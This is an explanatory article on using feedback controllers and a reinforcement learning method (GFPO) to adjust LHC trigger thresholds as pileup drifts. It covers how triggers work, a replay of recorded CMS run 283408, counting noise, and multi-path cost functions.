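# Group-Filtered Policy Optimization for setting trigger thresholds at the Large Hadron Collider

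## What a collider trigger does and why its thresholds need adjusting

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a ring-shaped particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. It sends two beams of protons around the ring in opposite directions. The protons travel in bunches, which cross inside large detectors up to forty million times a second. No experiment can store all the data its detector produces at that rate, so each one uses a trigger, a system that decides in real time which collision events to keep. Most of these decisions use thresholds, meaning that the trigger keeps an event if some measured quantity, such as a particle's energy, exceeds a set value.

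Group-Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) is a reinforcement learning method originally designed to shorten the reasoning of large language models. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that score well. *Learning to Trigger* (Ding, Emami et al., 2026) adapts GFPO to the LHC, where an action is a change of threshold. The trigger still judges each event by comparing it with a threshold, and the agent may raise or lower that threshold a little after each batch of a fixed number of consecutive events. The aim is to keep the rate of accepted events close to a target as conditions in the collider change, while losing as few interesting events as possible.

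### From a bunch crossing to a stored event

Forty million crossings a second is the maximum. The ring has 3,564 places for a bunch, 25 nanoseconds apart, but operators leave some of them empty. With about 2,500 bunches in each beam, there are on average some 30 million crossings a second, a figure given in *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) by the collaboration behind CMS, one of the LHC's two general-purpose experiments. A single crossing usually contains dozens of proton collisions. Physicists call everything the detector registers from one crossing an event.

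The trigger selects events in two stages. The first, Level-1, consists of custom electronics and has about 4 microseconds for each decision at CMS. The limit at ATLAS, the other general-purpose experiment, is 2.5 microseconds, according to *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (2024). Up to 160 more bunch crossings occur in 4 microseconds, so the electronics must process many crossings at once while the detector stores its readings. Level-1 has no time to reconstruct the tracks of charged particles, so it uses coarse readings from the calorimeters, which measure energy, and from the muon detectors. The detector's read-out speed limits Level-1 to passing on about 100,000 events a second, or one in 400 of the maximum crossing rate.

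The High-Level Trigger is software, which at ATLAS runs on around 60,000 processor cores. *The ATLAS Trigger System* (Toffolin, 2026) gives its typical decision time as 300 milliseconds, about 120,000 times as long as Level-1 has at ATLAS. That is enough time to use the full detector data and algorithms close to those that physicists later apply to stored events. Fast checks run early and reject most events before the slower ones start. About 3,000 events a second pass in the main ATLAS stream, while CMS stored roughly 7,000 a second in a typical fill of 2024. At 1.5 megabytes per event, the ATLAS stream alone still amounts to 4.5 gigabytes every second.

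"A discarded collision is gone for good," Yuxin Chen, the computer scientist who leads the machine-learning side of the GFPO work, told Castel (2026) in *Forty Million Collisions a Second*. The experiments reduce this loss somewhat by keeping partial records of some events. ATLAS, for example, writes 4.5-kilobyte records containing only the particles and jets that the High-Level Trigger has already reconstructed, at rates of up to 6,000 a second. But these records cover only events that Level-1 has accepted. To study collisions before any selection, physicists depend on a small sample that the experiments record at random.

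### Paths, menus and thresholds

A trigger path is one selection rule with its own threshold, and all the paths together form the trigger menu. An event passes a stage if at least one path accepts it. According to *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020), the CMS Level-1 menu held 350 to 400 rules between 2016 and 2018. The High-Level Trigger had around 600 more.

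*Performance of the CMS high-level trigger during LHC Run 2* (2024) lists some of the thresholds CMS used in 2018. The path for single isolated muons required a transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam) of at least 22 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) at Level-1 and 24 GeV at the High-Level Trigger, and it accepted 230 events a second. The path for single jets, the sprays of particles that a quark or gluon leaves behind, required 180 GeV at Level-1 and 500 GeV at the High-Level Trigger, and it accepted 16 events a second. The H_T path, which adds up the transverse momenta of all the jets in an event, required 360 GeV and then 1,050 GeV, and it also accepted 16 events a second.

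Jets are so common in proton collisions that only a very high threshold brings their rate down. Heavy or unknown particles tend to produce objects with high transverse momentum, while most ordinary events produce objects with lower transverse momentum. The background rate is the number of ordinary events per second that pass the trigger, and the signal efficiency is the fraction of sought-after events that the trigger keeps. Lowering the threshold raises both, so choosing a threshold means trading signal efficiency against background rate.

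Ding and colleagues work with two paths, an H_T trigger and an anomaly-detection (AD) trigger. The AD trigger keeps events that a neural network trained on ordinary events reconstructs badly. Traczyk reports in *Smarter decisions at the speed of collisions* that networks of this general type already run in the Level-1 triggers of both experiments. Each path compares a number with a threshold, so the same agent design can serve for either.

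### Why the rate changes when the threshold does not

A fill begins when operators inject protons into the LHC and ends when they dump the beams. In between comes the phase of stable collisions, ideally ten to fifteen hours long according to the ATLAS Collaboration's *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020). During a fill the experiments take data in runs, continuous periods with a stable detector configuration, and at ATLAS one run usually covers the whole fill. (Confusingly, physicists also write Run 2 and Run 3, with a capital, for the operating periods 2015–2018 and 2022–2026.)

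Pileup is the number of proton collisions that overlap in one bunch crossing. It tends to fall during a fill because collisions use up protons and the beams lose others, leaving fewer in each bunch to collide. *The CMS trigger system* (2016) gives the example of a twelve-hour fill at the end of 2012, during which pileup fell from about 30 to about 12. The yearly average at CMS, however, rose from 46 in 2022 to 57 in 2024, with peaks of about 80.

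The rate of a path that requires a single object, such as one energetic muon, grows roughly in proportion to pileup, because each additional collision in a crossing is another chance to produce that object. Energy sums are more sensitive to pileup. Level-1 has no tracks, so it cannot match a jet to one of the overlapping collisions. An H_T path adds all the jets together, and several ordinary collisions can jointly exceed a threshold that none of them would reach alone. *Performance of the ATLAS Trigger System in 2010* (2011) reported that the rates of triggers on summed and missing transverse energy did not scale linearly with luminosity, the measure of how intensely the beams collide.

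In the 2012 fill, a path whose rate was strictly proportional to pileup would have ended at 40% of its initial rate, and one whose rate followed the square of pileup would have ended at 16%. The rates of real paths each depend on pileup in their own way. CMS subtracts an estimate of the pileup energy from its Level-1 jets, which should reduce the drift but does not remove it. Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* that the whole distribution of H_T in a CMS run recorded in 2016 shifted towards lower values as pileup declined.

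So a threshold that suits the first hour is too strict for the tenth. The path then accepts fewer events than the read-out and storage could take, and some of the missing ones are events the physicists wanted. *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that experimenters tune their cuts for the worst case, usually high pileup, and that the trigger performs less well under normal conditions as a result. A threshold that suits the tenth hour is too loose at the start of the next fill. It lets through more events than the read-out can handle, and the detector cannot record anything for short intervals (dead time) while the electronics catch up. Dead time is arguably worse, because events of every kind are lost at once.

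### How operators hold the rate today

The main tool is the prescale, a number N that makes a path keep only every Nth event that satisfies its condition. ATLAS instead keeps each such event with probability 1/N. CMS prepares sets of prescales in advance, with one value per path, and calls each set a prescale column. In 2018 it had columns for average pileups of 55, 47 and 42, each tuned to give a total Level-1 rate of 100,000 events a second at the corresponding luminosity. As the beam weakened, CMS switched to a column with smaller prescales to use the freed capacity.

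The paths that most physics analyses use keep a prescale of one in every column, because a prescale discards events regardless of what they contain, including the best candidates, whereas a higher threshold removes the least energetic events first. The prescales that change during a fill mostly belong to calibration and monitoring paths, and to looser selections that the experiment has capacity for only late in the fill. ATLAS, for instance, switches on Level-1 paths with lower thresholds towards the end of fills to study B mesons. Chen and colleagues describe a similar scheme, in which paths with thresholds of 50, 40 and 30 GeV start with high prescales and receive smaller ones as luminosity drops. This lowers the effective threshold in a few coarse steps, which people work out beforehand for the luminosities they expect.

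The operators of the LHC can also keep pileup steady for part of a fill through luminosity levelling, in which they hold the collision intensity below what the beams could deliver at first, e.g. by adjusting the focusing. ATLAS asked for this in 2017, when a change in the pattern of bunches would have pushed pileup to 80 and forced the experiment to raise its thresholds, losing efficiency in many analyses. The LHC instead held pileup at 60 for the first few hours of each run. For Run 3, the plan was to keep luminosity constant for as long as ten hours per fill. The average output of the ATLAS High-Level Trigger then came close to its peak, compared with about two thirds of the peak in Run 2.

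Levelling weakens the case for an adaptive threshold more than papers on the subject suggest. If pileup stays flat for ten hours, the steady decline that disrupts an H_T trigger happens only in the rest of the fill. Levelling does not eliminate that decline, though, and Chen and colleagues list other things that change, including detector calibrations and non-collision backgrounds.

Chen told Castel that experts also retune the trigger system by hand between runs. ATLAS staffs its control room around the clock, and one of the specialists on call prepares the list of active triggers and their prescales. CMS deployed about a dozen High-Level Trigger menus a year from 2016 to 2018. Emami and colleagues write that larger changes to the selection rules can take weeks or months to assess and put in place.

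### How static the menus really are

Ding and colleagues describe trigger menus as "largely static and hand-tuned". *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly reports that experimenters set thresholds during commissioning and update them infrequently. The experiments' own documents support this for the thresholds of the main paths. According to *Performance of the ATLAS tau trigger in Run 3 and future prospects* (2026), ATLAS carried most of its thresholds over from Run 2 and kept the High-Level Trigger thresholds of its unprescaled tau-lepton paths constant throughout data taking in Run 3.

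This description is too strong for the menu as a whole. A menu includes its prescales, which change within a fill. In one 2022 ATLAS run, for example, prescale changes affected the output rate at around 8:30, 11:00 and 14:30. ATLAS also optimises the composition of its menu for several ranges of luminosity, and CMS says that its Level-1 menu "adapts to changes in beam or detector performance". A simulated trigger with one fixed threshold and no prescales is therefore cruder than what either experiment operated, and beating it does not show that an agent would improve on their actual practice.

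There are good reasons to keep some thresholds constant. ATLAS wanted its Run 3 menu to stay consistent with the previous one so that physicists could analyse both sets of data together. It also worked to keep the thresholds for single electrons and muons near 25 GeV as luminosity rose, because those paths collect most of the W and Z bosons that decay to electrons or muons. The case for a fixed threshold is weaker for an H_T or anomaly-detection path, because pileup directly affects the measured quantity, so the same cut on H_T has a different effect at a pileup of 30 than at a pileup of 12.

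### The people and the dates

The work belongs to a longer effort at Chicago, Michigan and Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory near Chicago. Chen and the physicist David Miller lead a project to build what the University of Chicago's *A Data Driven Trigger System for the Large Hadron Collider* calls a "principled, white-box trigger system", which physicists can explain with what they already know. Shaghayegh Emami, a doctoral student at Michigan, led the part the team calls the self-driving trigger. It won a poster award at the Fast Machine Learning for Science conference in 2024, and the full paper followed in January 2026. The method in that paper adjusts thresholds with conventional feedback control, without a learning agent.

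Zixin Ding, then Chen's doctoral student, pursued reinforcement learning in parallel. She presented an early version, *RL-Driven Anomaly Detection for Adaptive Trigger Menus at the LHC* (Ding, 2025), at a Columbia University workshop on 17 June 2025. It adjusted thresholds from one batch to the next using deep Q-learning, an older technique in which a neural network estimates the long-term value of each possible action. *Learning to Trigger* introduced GFPO. The team posted the preprint on 22 June 2026, and the paper also appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Castel's interview with Chen on 3 November 2026 brought the method to a wider readership.

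CERN (2026) switched off the LHC on 29 June, a week after the preprint appeared, to rebuild it as the High-Luminosity LHC. The new machine should start in 2030. Until then, a threshold controller can run only on simulated and recorded collisions.

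## Replaying a recorded run as a test bed

Recorded collisions can replace a live trigger for testing because the threshold does not affect them. An event has the same H_T whether or not the trigger keeps it. A program can therefore read a recorded run in its original order, divide it into batches, and count how many events in each batch would have passed the current threshold. It converts that count into a rate and gives it to the controller, which sets the threshold for the next batch. The program can test several controllers on the same events.

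The recording has to include the events that a trigger would normally reject. Ordinary physics data lack everything below the thresholds in force at the time, so nobody can use them to work out how many more events a looser threshold would have accepted.

### Run 283408

CMS has a suitable recording in a stream called ZeroBias. Random triggers select its events, requiring only that filled bunches cross in the detector. The experiment uses the stream mainly for diagnostics and prescales it heavily. Nearly all of its events are ordinary, and Emami and colleagues treat the whole stream as background. Any rare signal events it contains are too few to affect the rate.

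CERN's *CMS releases 13 TeV proton collision data from 2016* (2024) announced the public release of over 70 terabytes of collision data and 830 terabytes of matching simulation. Emami and colleagues used run 283408, the longest run in the release's last two data-taking periods, G and H. It lasted 16 hours and 28 minutes and contains 1.99 million ZeroBias events. That is about 34 events a second, or roughly one in every 1.2 million crossings at the maximum rate of forty million crossings a second.

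Physicists follow the decline in pileup during the run by counting primary vertices (N_PV), the points from which charged-particle tracks spread out. Each vertex marks one collision, although collisions very close together can look like one.

A replay needs only three numbers per event: H_T, the anomaly score and N_PV. Ding has posted these numbers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, along with the jets the team used to calculate them. The files total about 1.5 gigabytes, so anyone can repeat the tests on a laptop.

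### The two triggers

Both triggers use the jets that Level-1 found, up to eight per event. The H_T trigger adds up their transverse momenta:

$$H_T=\sum_{j\in J}p_T^{\,j},\qquad J=\{\,j:\ p_T^{\,j}>20\ \text{GeV},\ |\eta^{\,j}|<2.5\,\}$$

Here $p_T^{\,j}$ is the transverse momentum of jet $j$, and $\eta^{\,j}$ is its pseudorapidity, a measure of direction that is zero at right angles to the beam and grows towards the beam line. The limit of 2.5 excludes jets within about 9 degrees of the beam. An event with jets of 70, 45, 25 and 15 GeV, all inside that limit, has an H_T of 140 GeV, because the last jet falls below the 20 GeV cut. This cut adds to the pileup problem, because a few extra GeV from overlapping collisions can push a jet over it and raise H_T by the jet's entire momentum.

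The AD trigger uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. The input consists of 25 numbers: the transverse momentum, pseudorapidity and azimuthal angle (the direction around the beam) of eight jets, plus N_PV. One layer, the encoder, reduces them to two numbers, the so-called latent space. Another, the decoder, turns these two back into 25. The anomaly score, which is high for unusual events, is the mean squared difference between the input $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat x$:

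$$s(x)=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2$$

Emami and colleagues tried latent spaces of several sizes and found that, at the same background rate, the smaller ones kept more signal events, including more that the H_T trigger missed. A small network is also more like those that ATLAS and CMS have put into their trigger hardware. The AD trigger complements the H_T trigger by recovering some of the signal events below the H_T threshold, nearly all of which the H_T trigger rejects.

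The team included N_PV in the input so the network could learn how jets change with pileup. N_PV comes from tracks, which Level-1 does not have, so a live version would need another estimate of pileup, perhaps from the measured luminosity.

Emami and colleagues trained one autoencoder for the simulated stream, using a separate sample of simulated background, and another for the recorded run, using Run 283876, the second-longest of the year, so the training and test events are separate. Run numbers published by the CMS Collaboration place both runs in period H. The training run has the higher number, which means it came after the test run, whereas a live system would have to learn from an earlier run.

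Ding and colleagues used files with the same division. They describe their agent as transferring from simulation to real data without fine-tuning. For the AD trigger, this applies to the agent that moves the threshold, but the network that produces the scores is a new one trained on real events.

### A simulated fill

The team developed its controllers on simulated events and kept Run 283408 for testing. The simulated background consists of minimum-bias events, which are ordinary collisions that pass only a very loose selection. A simulation of the CMS detector as it was in 2016 turns these collisions into detector readings.

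Simulated events have no time order, and the pileup of each is drawn at random from the distribution for all of 2016. To imitate a fill, Emami and colleagues sort the events from high to low N_PV and add random noise to the ordering. Without the noise, all events in a batch would have almost the same N_PV. In a real fill, the average falls slowly while individual crossings scatter widely around it. If the average is 25 and the scatter follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events, the standard deviation is 5.

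Unlike a real fill, the resulting stream covers a year's range of pileup, so its drift can be larger than that of a single run. The stream moves slowly through the pileup values that were common in 2016 and quickly through the rare ones at either end, whereas in a real fill without levelling, pileup tends to fall fastest at the start. Pileup is also the only thing that changes in the stream. Emami and colleagues note that simulation does not fully capture evolving noise patterns or hardware changes, so they regard the recorded run as the decisive test.

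### The two signals

The team cannot measure signal efficiency from the background stream, because the stream contains practically no signal events. The team therefore keeps a library of simulated signal events from two processes.

One process is the production of top-quark pairs, which is well understood. The team uses events in which each top quark decays into three lighter quarks, so each event contains six quarks, most of which produce jets. A top quark has a mass of about 173 GeV, so these events contain a lot of energy and are easy to select. In the simulated stream, a fixed threshold on either path already keeps more than 90% of them, so a controller has little room to improve.

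In the other process, which is hypothetical, a Higgs boson decays into two new particles with masses between 12 and 60 GeV, and each of those decays into a pair of b quarks. The four quarks share the Higgs boson's 125 GeV, or about 30 GeV each. Their jets are not far above the 20 GeV cut and look much more like background, so the efficiency for this signal should depend more strongly on the threshold.

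For each batch, the program also applies the current threshold to a set of signal events, kept separate from the background stream, and records the fraction that passes. In the simulated fill, Emami and colleagues order the signal events by N_PV, as they do the background events. For the recorded run, they randomly match each real event with signal events that have the same N_PV.

The matching is needed because pileup also adds to the H_T of signal events. If the library had the same average pileup throughout, signal events late in the run would have too much H_T, and the efficiency there would look higher than it was.

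The simulated signal events are matched to the recorded data only in pileup. If part of the calorimeter became noisy in the middle of the run, the background rate would rise and the controller would raise the threshold, but the simulated signal events would contain none of that noise. The efficiencies quoted for real data therefore depend partly on simulation, unlike the background rates.

### Counting noise

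Emami and colleagues give a single path the whole Level-1 budget of 100,000 events a second (100 kHz), far more than it would get in a real menu. The target is therefore one event in 400, or 0.25%. (The figure in kHz is nominal. ZeroBias contains only filled crossings, and at thirty million of those a second, one in 400 would be 75 kHz.)

A batch of 20,000 events should therefore contain about 50 that pass. That number fluctuates even if the threshold is exactly right, just as a fair coin does not give 50 heads in every hundred throws. For a count of independent rare events, the typical spread is the square root of the expected number, here about 7. Each accepted event stands for 2 kHz, so the spread in the measured rate is 14 kHz. In general, if $f$ is the crossing rate, $r$ the true rate of accepted events and $n$ the batch size, the spread is

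$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{r\,f}{n}}$$

Emami and colleagues use batches of 50,000 events when they plot signal efficiency in simulation. For a batch of that size, the expected number of accepted events is 125, and the spread in the estimated trigger rate is about 9 kHz. Halving that spread requires a batch four times as large.

Larger batches leave the controller fewer chances to act. Run 283408 provides about 100 batches of 20,000 events or 40 batches of 50,000. At the stated event rate, the smaller batches last 10 minutes each and the larger ones 25, although Emami and colleagues give about 12 minutes for the smaller ones.

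The noise also limits the in-band fraction, the share of time steps in which the measured rate lies inside the tolerance band. The table shows how often a perfectly set threshold would give a measured rate within 10% of the target. The 5% target in the first row comes from earlier versions of the test bed.

| Target | Events per batch | Expected to pass | Typical spread | Batches within 10% of target |
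|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 125 | 11 | 75% |
| 0.25% | 20,000 | 50 | 7 | 56% |
| 0.25% | 50,000 | 125 | 11 | 74% |
| 0.25% | 154,000 | 385 | 20 | 95% |

With batches of 20,000, even a perfect controller would miss a band of this width almost half the time. To be inside the band 95% of the time, it would have to wait 76 minutes between changes, and pileup would drift in the meantime.

### Batch size, target and tolerance

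The team has changed these settings over the years. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in LHC Triggers*, by Chen, Ding and colleagues, used 2015 CMS data in batches of 2,500 events, with a target of 5% and a tolerance band from 4.5% to 5.5%. Ding's early reinforcement learning version used 2016 data but kept the 5% target, which she called a proof of concept. A real Level-1 trigger could not run at that target, because 5% of forty million events a second is two million, twenty times what the read-out can handle. However, the higher target makes the measured rate much less noisy for a given batch size.

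Emami and colleagues lowered the target to a realistic 0.25% and used batches of 20,000 events on the recorded run. They say that rates stay within a tolerance band but do not state its width in the text. The closest figure they give is 4 kHz, which they use to scale rate errors when one controller handles both paths. A tolerance of 4 kHz would be very strict, because even with a perfect threshold only about 28% of batches would fall within 4 kHz of the target.

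The settings Ding and colleagues chose for the GFPO agent are less clear. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* gives symbols for their target and tolerance, $r_B^\star$ and $\delta_B$, but no numbers, and does not mention a batch size. The data files are the same as before, but the settings could still differ.

The possibilities are narrower, however, because according to the survey, one version of the agent reached an in-band fraction of 0.99 for the H_T trigger on Run 283408. No controller can predict the random fluctuation in the next batch, so with a 100 kHz target, a fraction of 0.99 would require a band of about 36 kHz on either side of the target for batches of 20,000 events, or 23 kHz for batches of 50,000. Ding and colleagues therefore probably did not combine the settings of Emami and colleagues with a narrow band. They may have used a wide band, larger batches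 or a higher target, or measured the rate over several batches at once. For example, a 5% target with batches of 20,000 would be enough, because about 1,000 events would pass and a band of 10% would be more than three times the spread.

In-band fractions from the two papers are therefore comparable only if the settings match. Comparisons within one paper are fair because all controllers use the same band and batches.

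### What a replay can and cannot show

A replay is a good test of whether a controller developed on sorted simulation can follow the drift of a real detector, because the recorded run contains whatever happened to CMS during those sixteen hours, including effects that nobody thought to simulate.

The replay contains far fewer events than a live trigger would see in the same time. In the ten minutes that one batch takes, the collider can produce 24 billion crossings, and a trigger at the target rate would accept 60 million of them. A single second would provide 100,000 accepted events, with a spread of about 300, or 0.3%. Nearly all of the counting noise in the replay therefore comes from the small size of the ZeroBias sample. A controller that does well in the replay because it copes with noisy counts might have much less of an advantage in a real trigger. Emami and colleagues acknowledge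 this limitation, calling the run a "realistic, publicly available proxy" for changing conditions, not a faithful model of online operation.

Short disturbances are almost undetectable at this resolution. A detector channel that malfunctioned for thirty seconds would affect about 1,000 of the 20,000 events in a batch. In a live trigger, the same fault could cause dead time and block later events, but in the replay, exceeding the target only lowers the controller's score.

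A single run is also a small sample. Over 100 batches, chance shifts a controller's in-band fraction by about 5 percentage points if the controller is inside the band half the time, and by about 3 points if it is inside 90% of the time. Running all controllers on the same events removes some of this uncertainty from the comparison, but they could still rank differently on a run with a different starting pileup or an interruption.

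## Holding the rate with fixed thresholds and feedback controllers

A learning agent is worth its complexity only if it beats simpler ways of setting a threshold. Emami and colleagues tested several simpler methods on the simulated fill and the recorded run, ranging from a fixed threshold to a controller that adjusts two trigger paths at once.

### A threshold that never moves

The fixed threshold is chosen so that a path meets the 100 kHz target in the first few batches. Pileup is highest then, so the rate should stay under the limit for the rest of the fill. At the start of the simulated fill, the H_T trigger keeps 94.5% of the top-quark pairs and 18.5% of the Higgs decays to four b quarks, while the AD trigger keeps 93.3% and 18.9%.

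Both rates then fall as pileup drops, and the signal efficiencies fall with them. This is expected for H_T, but the AD trigger drifts in much the same way, even though its network takes the number of vertices as an input and could in principle correct for pileup. This is probably because events with more pileup contain more jets, and the network, which compresses every event into two numbers, reproduces these events less accurately.

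Run 283408 shows the same drift from a lower starting point. Its H_T trigger initially keeps 86.0% of the top-quark pairs and 11.3% of the Higgs decays, while its AD trigger keeps 85.6% and 11.7%. The threshold seems to have to be stricter for real events than for simulated ones to achieve the same rejection. In the other recorded run, the H_T threshold that accepts one event in 400 is 227.5 GeV, compared with 205 GeV in simulation.

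### Correcting the threshold after each batch

A feedback controller compares the measured rate with the target and moves the threshold to reduce the difference. The standard version is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

$$\Delta u(t)=K_P\,e(t)+K_I\int_0^t e(t')\,dt'+K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the change in the threshold, and the error $e$ is the measured rate minus the target. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are called gains. The controller acts once per batch, so the integral is a sum of the errors over all batches so far, and the derivative is the difference between the last two errors.

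The proportional term responds to the current error, so it raises the threshold more when the rate is further above the target. The integral term adds up past errors, so a small error that persists eventually produces a large correction. The derivative term strengthens the correction while the error is growing and weakens it while the error is shrinking, which helps prevent overshooting.

Suppose the H_T threshold is 205 GeV and each batch has 20,000 events, so that 50 should pass and each of them stands for 2 kHz. In the previous batch 48 events passed, and in the latest one 44, which gives errors of −4 and −12 kHz. The errors since the start of the run add up to −30 kHz. With made-up gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.05 GeV per kHz for the proportional, integral and derivative terms, the correction is

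$$\Delta u=0.1\,(-12)+0.01\,(-30)+0.05\,(-12+4)=-1.2-0.3-0.4=-1.9\ \text{GeV}$$

The threshold for the next batch is therefore 203.1 GeV. If one GeV changes the rate by 4 kHz in this region, the rate should rise by about 8 kHz, or two thirds of the shortfall.

However, a count of 44 is within the typical spread of 7 around 50. The threshold may already have been right, in which case the correction makes the rate 8 kHz too high. A controller cannot distinguish a real drift from a chance fluctuation using only one batch.

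### Dropping the integral term and tuning the rest

Emami and colleagues compared controllers with various gains and found that the integral term had no significant effect, so they dropped it and used a PD controller. They noted that the derivative term brought only a modest improvement.

The form of the controller helps to explain this. The formula gives a change in the threshold, so the threshold itself is the starting value plus all the changes made so far. Without the integral term, and counting the error before the first batch as zero, the threshold after $N$ batches is

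$$u_N=u_0+K_P\sum_{n=1}^{N}e_n+K_D\,e_N$$

The threshold already contains the sum of all past errors, and a separate integral term would add them up a second time.

That second sum would still help correct the lag of a PD controller, which always keeps the rate slightly below the target while pileup falls steadily. But this lag is small compared with the counting noise. A controller with only a proportional term corrects a share $g$ of each measured error. (In the example above, $g$ is 0.1 GeV per kHz times 4 kHz per GeV, or 0.4.) If the rate would drift by $d$ per batch without control, the lag is $d/g$. The controller also responds to the counting noise $\sigma$, which makes the true rate fluctuate with a spread of $\sigma\sqrt{g/(2-g)}$. The table assumes that a fixed threshold would lose half its rate over 100 batches, so $d$ is 0.5 kHz, and that $\sigma$ is 14 kHz.

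| Share of error corrected per batch | Lag behind the drift | Spread added to the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 kHz | 3 kHz |
| 0.2 | 2.5 kHz | 5 kHz |
| 0.4 | 1.3 kHz | 7 kHz |
| 1.0 | 0.5 kHz | 14 kHz |

Raising the gain $g$ reduces lag but makes the controller respond more to noise. Above $g=2$, each correction overshoots the target by more than the original error, so the swings in the rate keep growing.

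The team chose the gains by grid search, trying every combination of values from a list and keeping the best. It ran a separate search for each path because the two thresholds have different units. Ding, who calls the gains hard to tune, tuned them on simulated background. The table suggests that the exact values are not critical, at least for a drift this slow, because between 0.1 and 0.4 both the lag and the added spread are well below the 14 kHz of noise in any single measurement.

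### How much signal the PD controller recovers

In simulation, the PD controller removes the drift and records up to about 70% more signal events over the whole fill than the fixed threshold. On Run 283408, with the same controller gains, the improvement is up to about 25%. The simulated fill covers a whole year's range of pileup, which probably explains much of the difference.

The 70% increase must refer to the Higgs decays, because the fixed threshold misses too few top-quark pairs for an increase that large. The fixed threshold keeps fewer than one in five Higgs decays, so a 70% increase means at most 13 more events out of every hundred. If the 25% increase on real data also refers to the Higgs decays, it means about 3 more out of every hundred.

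The PD controller keeps more signal than the fixed threshold because it uses the full 100 kHz budget, part of which the fixed threshold leaves unused, not because it selects events better. The threshold of a single path determines both the background rate and the signal efficiency at any given moment, so any controller that held the rate at exactly 100 kHz would have the same threshold and the same efficiency. With one path, a learning agent can therefore improve on a PD controller only by following the target more closely or by using the slack within the tolerance band.

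Emami and colleagues write that the controller keeps the rate within the desired band, and their plots mark 90 and 110 kHz. This claim can only describe the trend, because batches of 20,000 events have too much counting noise for every batch to stay within the band. They attribute the remaining variation to the limited batch size.

### Two paths with one budget

A PD controller adjusts one threshold to meet one target rate. When the H_T and AD triggers run together, they share the 100 kHz budget, and many pairs of thresholds give the same total rate. A strict H_T threshold with a loose AD threshold can produce the same rate as the reverse. Two separate PD loops would each need a target, and it is not obvious how to divide the budget between them, particularly because some events pass both triggers but count only once towards the total.

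The team therefore replaces the error with a cost, a weighted sum of deviations from several goals:

$$C=\sum_i\frac{f_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Each $f_i$ measures how far the system is from one goal, and $\sigma_i$ is the deviation the experimenters consider acceptable. A deviation of $\sigma_i$ adds 1 to the cost, whatever the goal. The controller looks for the pair of thresholds with the lowest cost.

The idea has a precedent at LHCb, an LHC experiment that specialises in particles containing b and c quarks. *Design and performance of the LHCb trigger and full real-time reconstruction* (2018) describes how the collaboration divides the rate of its hardware trigger among five paths. A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection and recombination, sets the thresholds to minimise

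$$\sum_i w_i\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\varepsilon_i^{\max}}\right)^2$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the efficiency for one simulated signal, $\varepsilon_i^{\max}$ its maximum, and $w_i$ the priority that the collaboration gives it. LHCb did this once the LHC had reached its nominal number of bunches for the year. Emami and colleagues instead minimise their cost again for every batch, and they test three versions of it.

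**Signal against rate.** The first version has two terms:

$$C_1=\frac{|r_b-r_t|}{\sigma_b}+\frac{1-\varepsilon_s}{\sigma_s},\qquad \sigma_b=4\ \text{kHz},\quad \sigma_s=0.05$$

Here $r_b$ is the total background rate, $r_t$ the target, and $\varepsilon_s$ the efficiency for both signals together. Missing the target by 4 kHz carries the same penalty as losing 5 percentage points of signal efficiency. Loosening a threshold to let in another 4% of background is unlikely to gain that much signal, so these weights keep the rate close to the target, and the signal term mainly determines how the rate is split between the paths.

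**Bandwidth for the AD trigger.** An experiment may want to reserve capacity for a new trigger whose value is still uncertain. The second version does this through the rate of events that only the AD trigger accepts, $r_{AD}^{ex}$:

$$C_2=\frac{|r_b-r_t|}{\sigma_b}+\frac{|\varepsilon_{t\bar t}-0.9|}{\sigma_{t\bar t}}+\frac{|r_{AD}^{ex}-p\,r_t|}{\sigma_{AD}}$$

With $p=0.5$, the AD trigger should contribute 50 kHz of its own. The scales are 0.05 for the top-quark efficiency $\varepsilon_{t\bar t}$ and 16 kHz for the reserved rate. In an earlier presentation, Chen and colleagues used the same weights in different units but reserved only 30%.

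The middle term of the cost penalises a top-quark efficiency above 90% as much as one below, although keeping more top quarks does no harm. In simulation either trigger alone exceeds 90%, and thresholds strict enough to bring the efficiency down would make the total rate miss its target, so even a controller with perfect foresight cannot satisfy all three terms at all times. Emami and colleagues take this as evidence that the priorities in the cost work as intended, but penalising only efficiencies below 90% would avoid the conflict.

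**Computing load.** Every event that Level-1 accepts uses processor time in the High-Level Trigger. The third version adds two penalties to $C_1$, one for the average number of jets per accepted event and one for the path that accepted it. An event counts as 4 units if the AD trigger accepted it and 1 if only the H_T trigger did. This ratio comes from CMS measurements in which jet algorithms took about 150 of the 600 milliseconds spent on an average event. Each penalty applies only when the average exceeds a reference value, which the team took from the first version's results.

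Those reference values also show how the first version divided its budget. The average path cost was 2.5 in simulation and 3.5 on real data. Since the path cost is 1 for the H_T trigger and 4 for the AD trigger, the AD trigger accepted about half of the recorded background events in simulation and five out of six on real data. When computing cost is taken into account, the H_T trigger dominates in simulation, with no significant loss of total signal efficiency.

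### The value of seeing the next batch

The team first used an ideal controller to check the cost functions separately from the method of minimising them. For each batch, it tries a 100 by 100 grid of threshold pairs on the coming data and applies the best pair to that same data. No real controller could see the data in advance, but this one gives the lowest cost that the grid allows.

The best pair of thresholds moves slowly through the fill, mostly downwards with some random wandering, so a realistic controller can search near its current position. The local controller tries a window of 10 by 10 pairs, up to 20 units either side of the current thresholds, using only batches that have already passed. It then averages the best pairs from the last five batches and applies the result to the next batch. Averaging smooths out noise, but it relies on data that are on average three batches old,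 or about half an hour on the recorded run.

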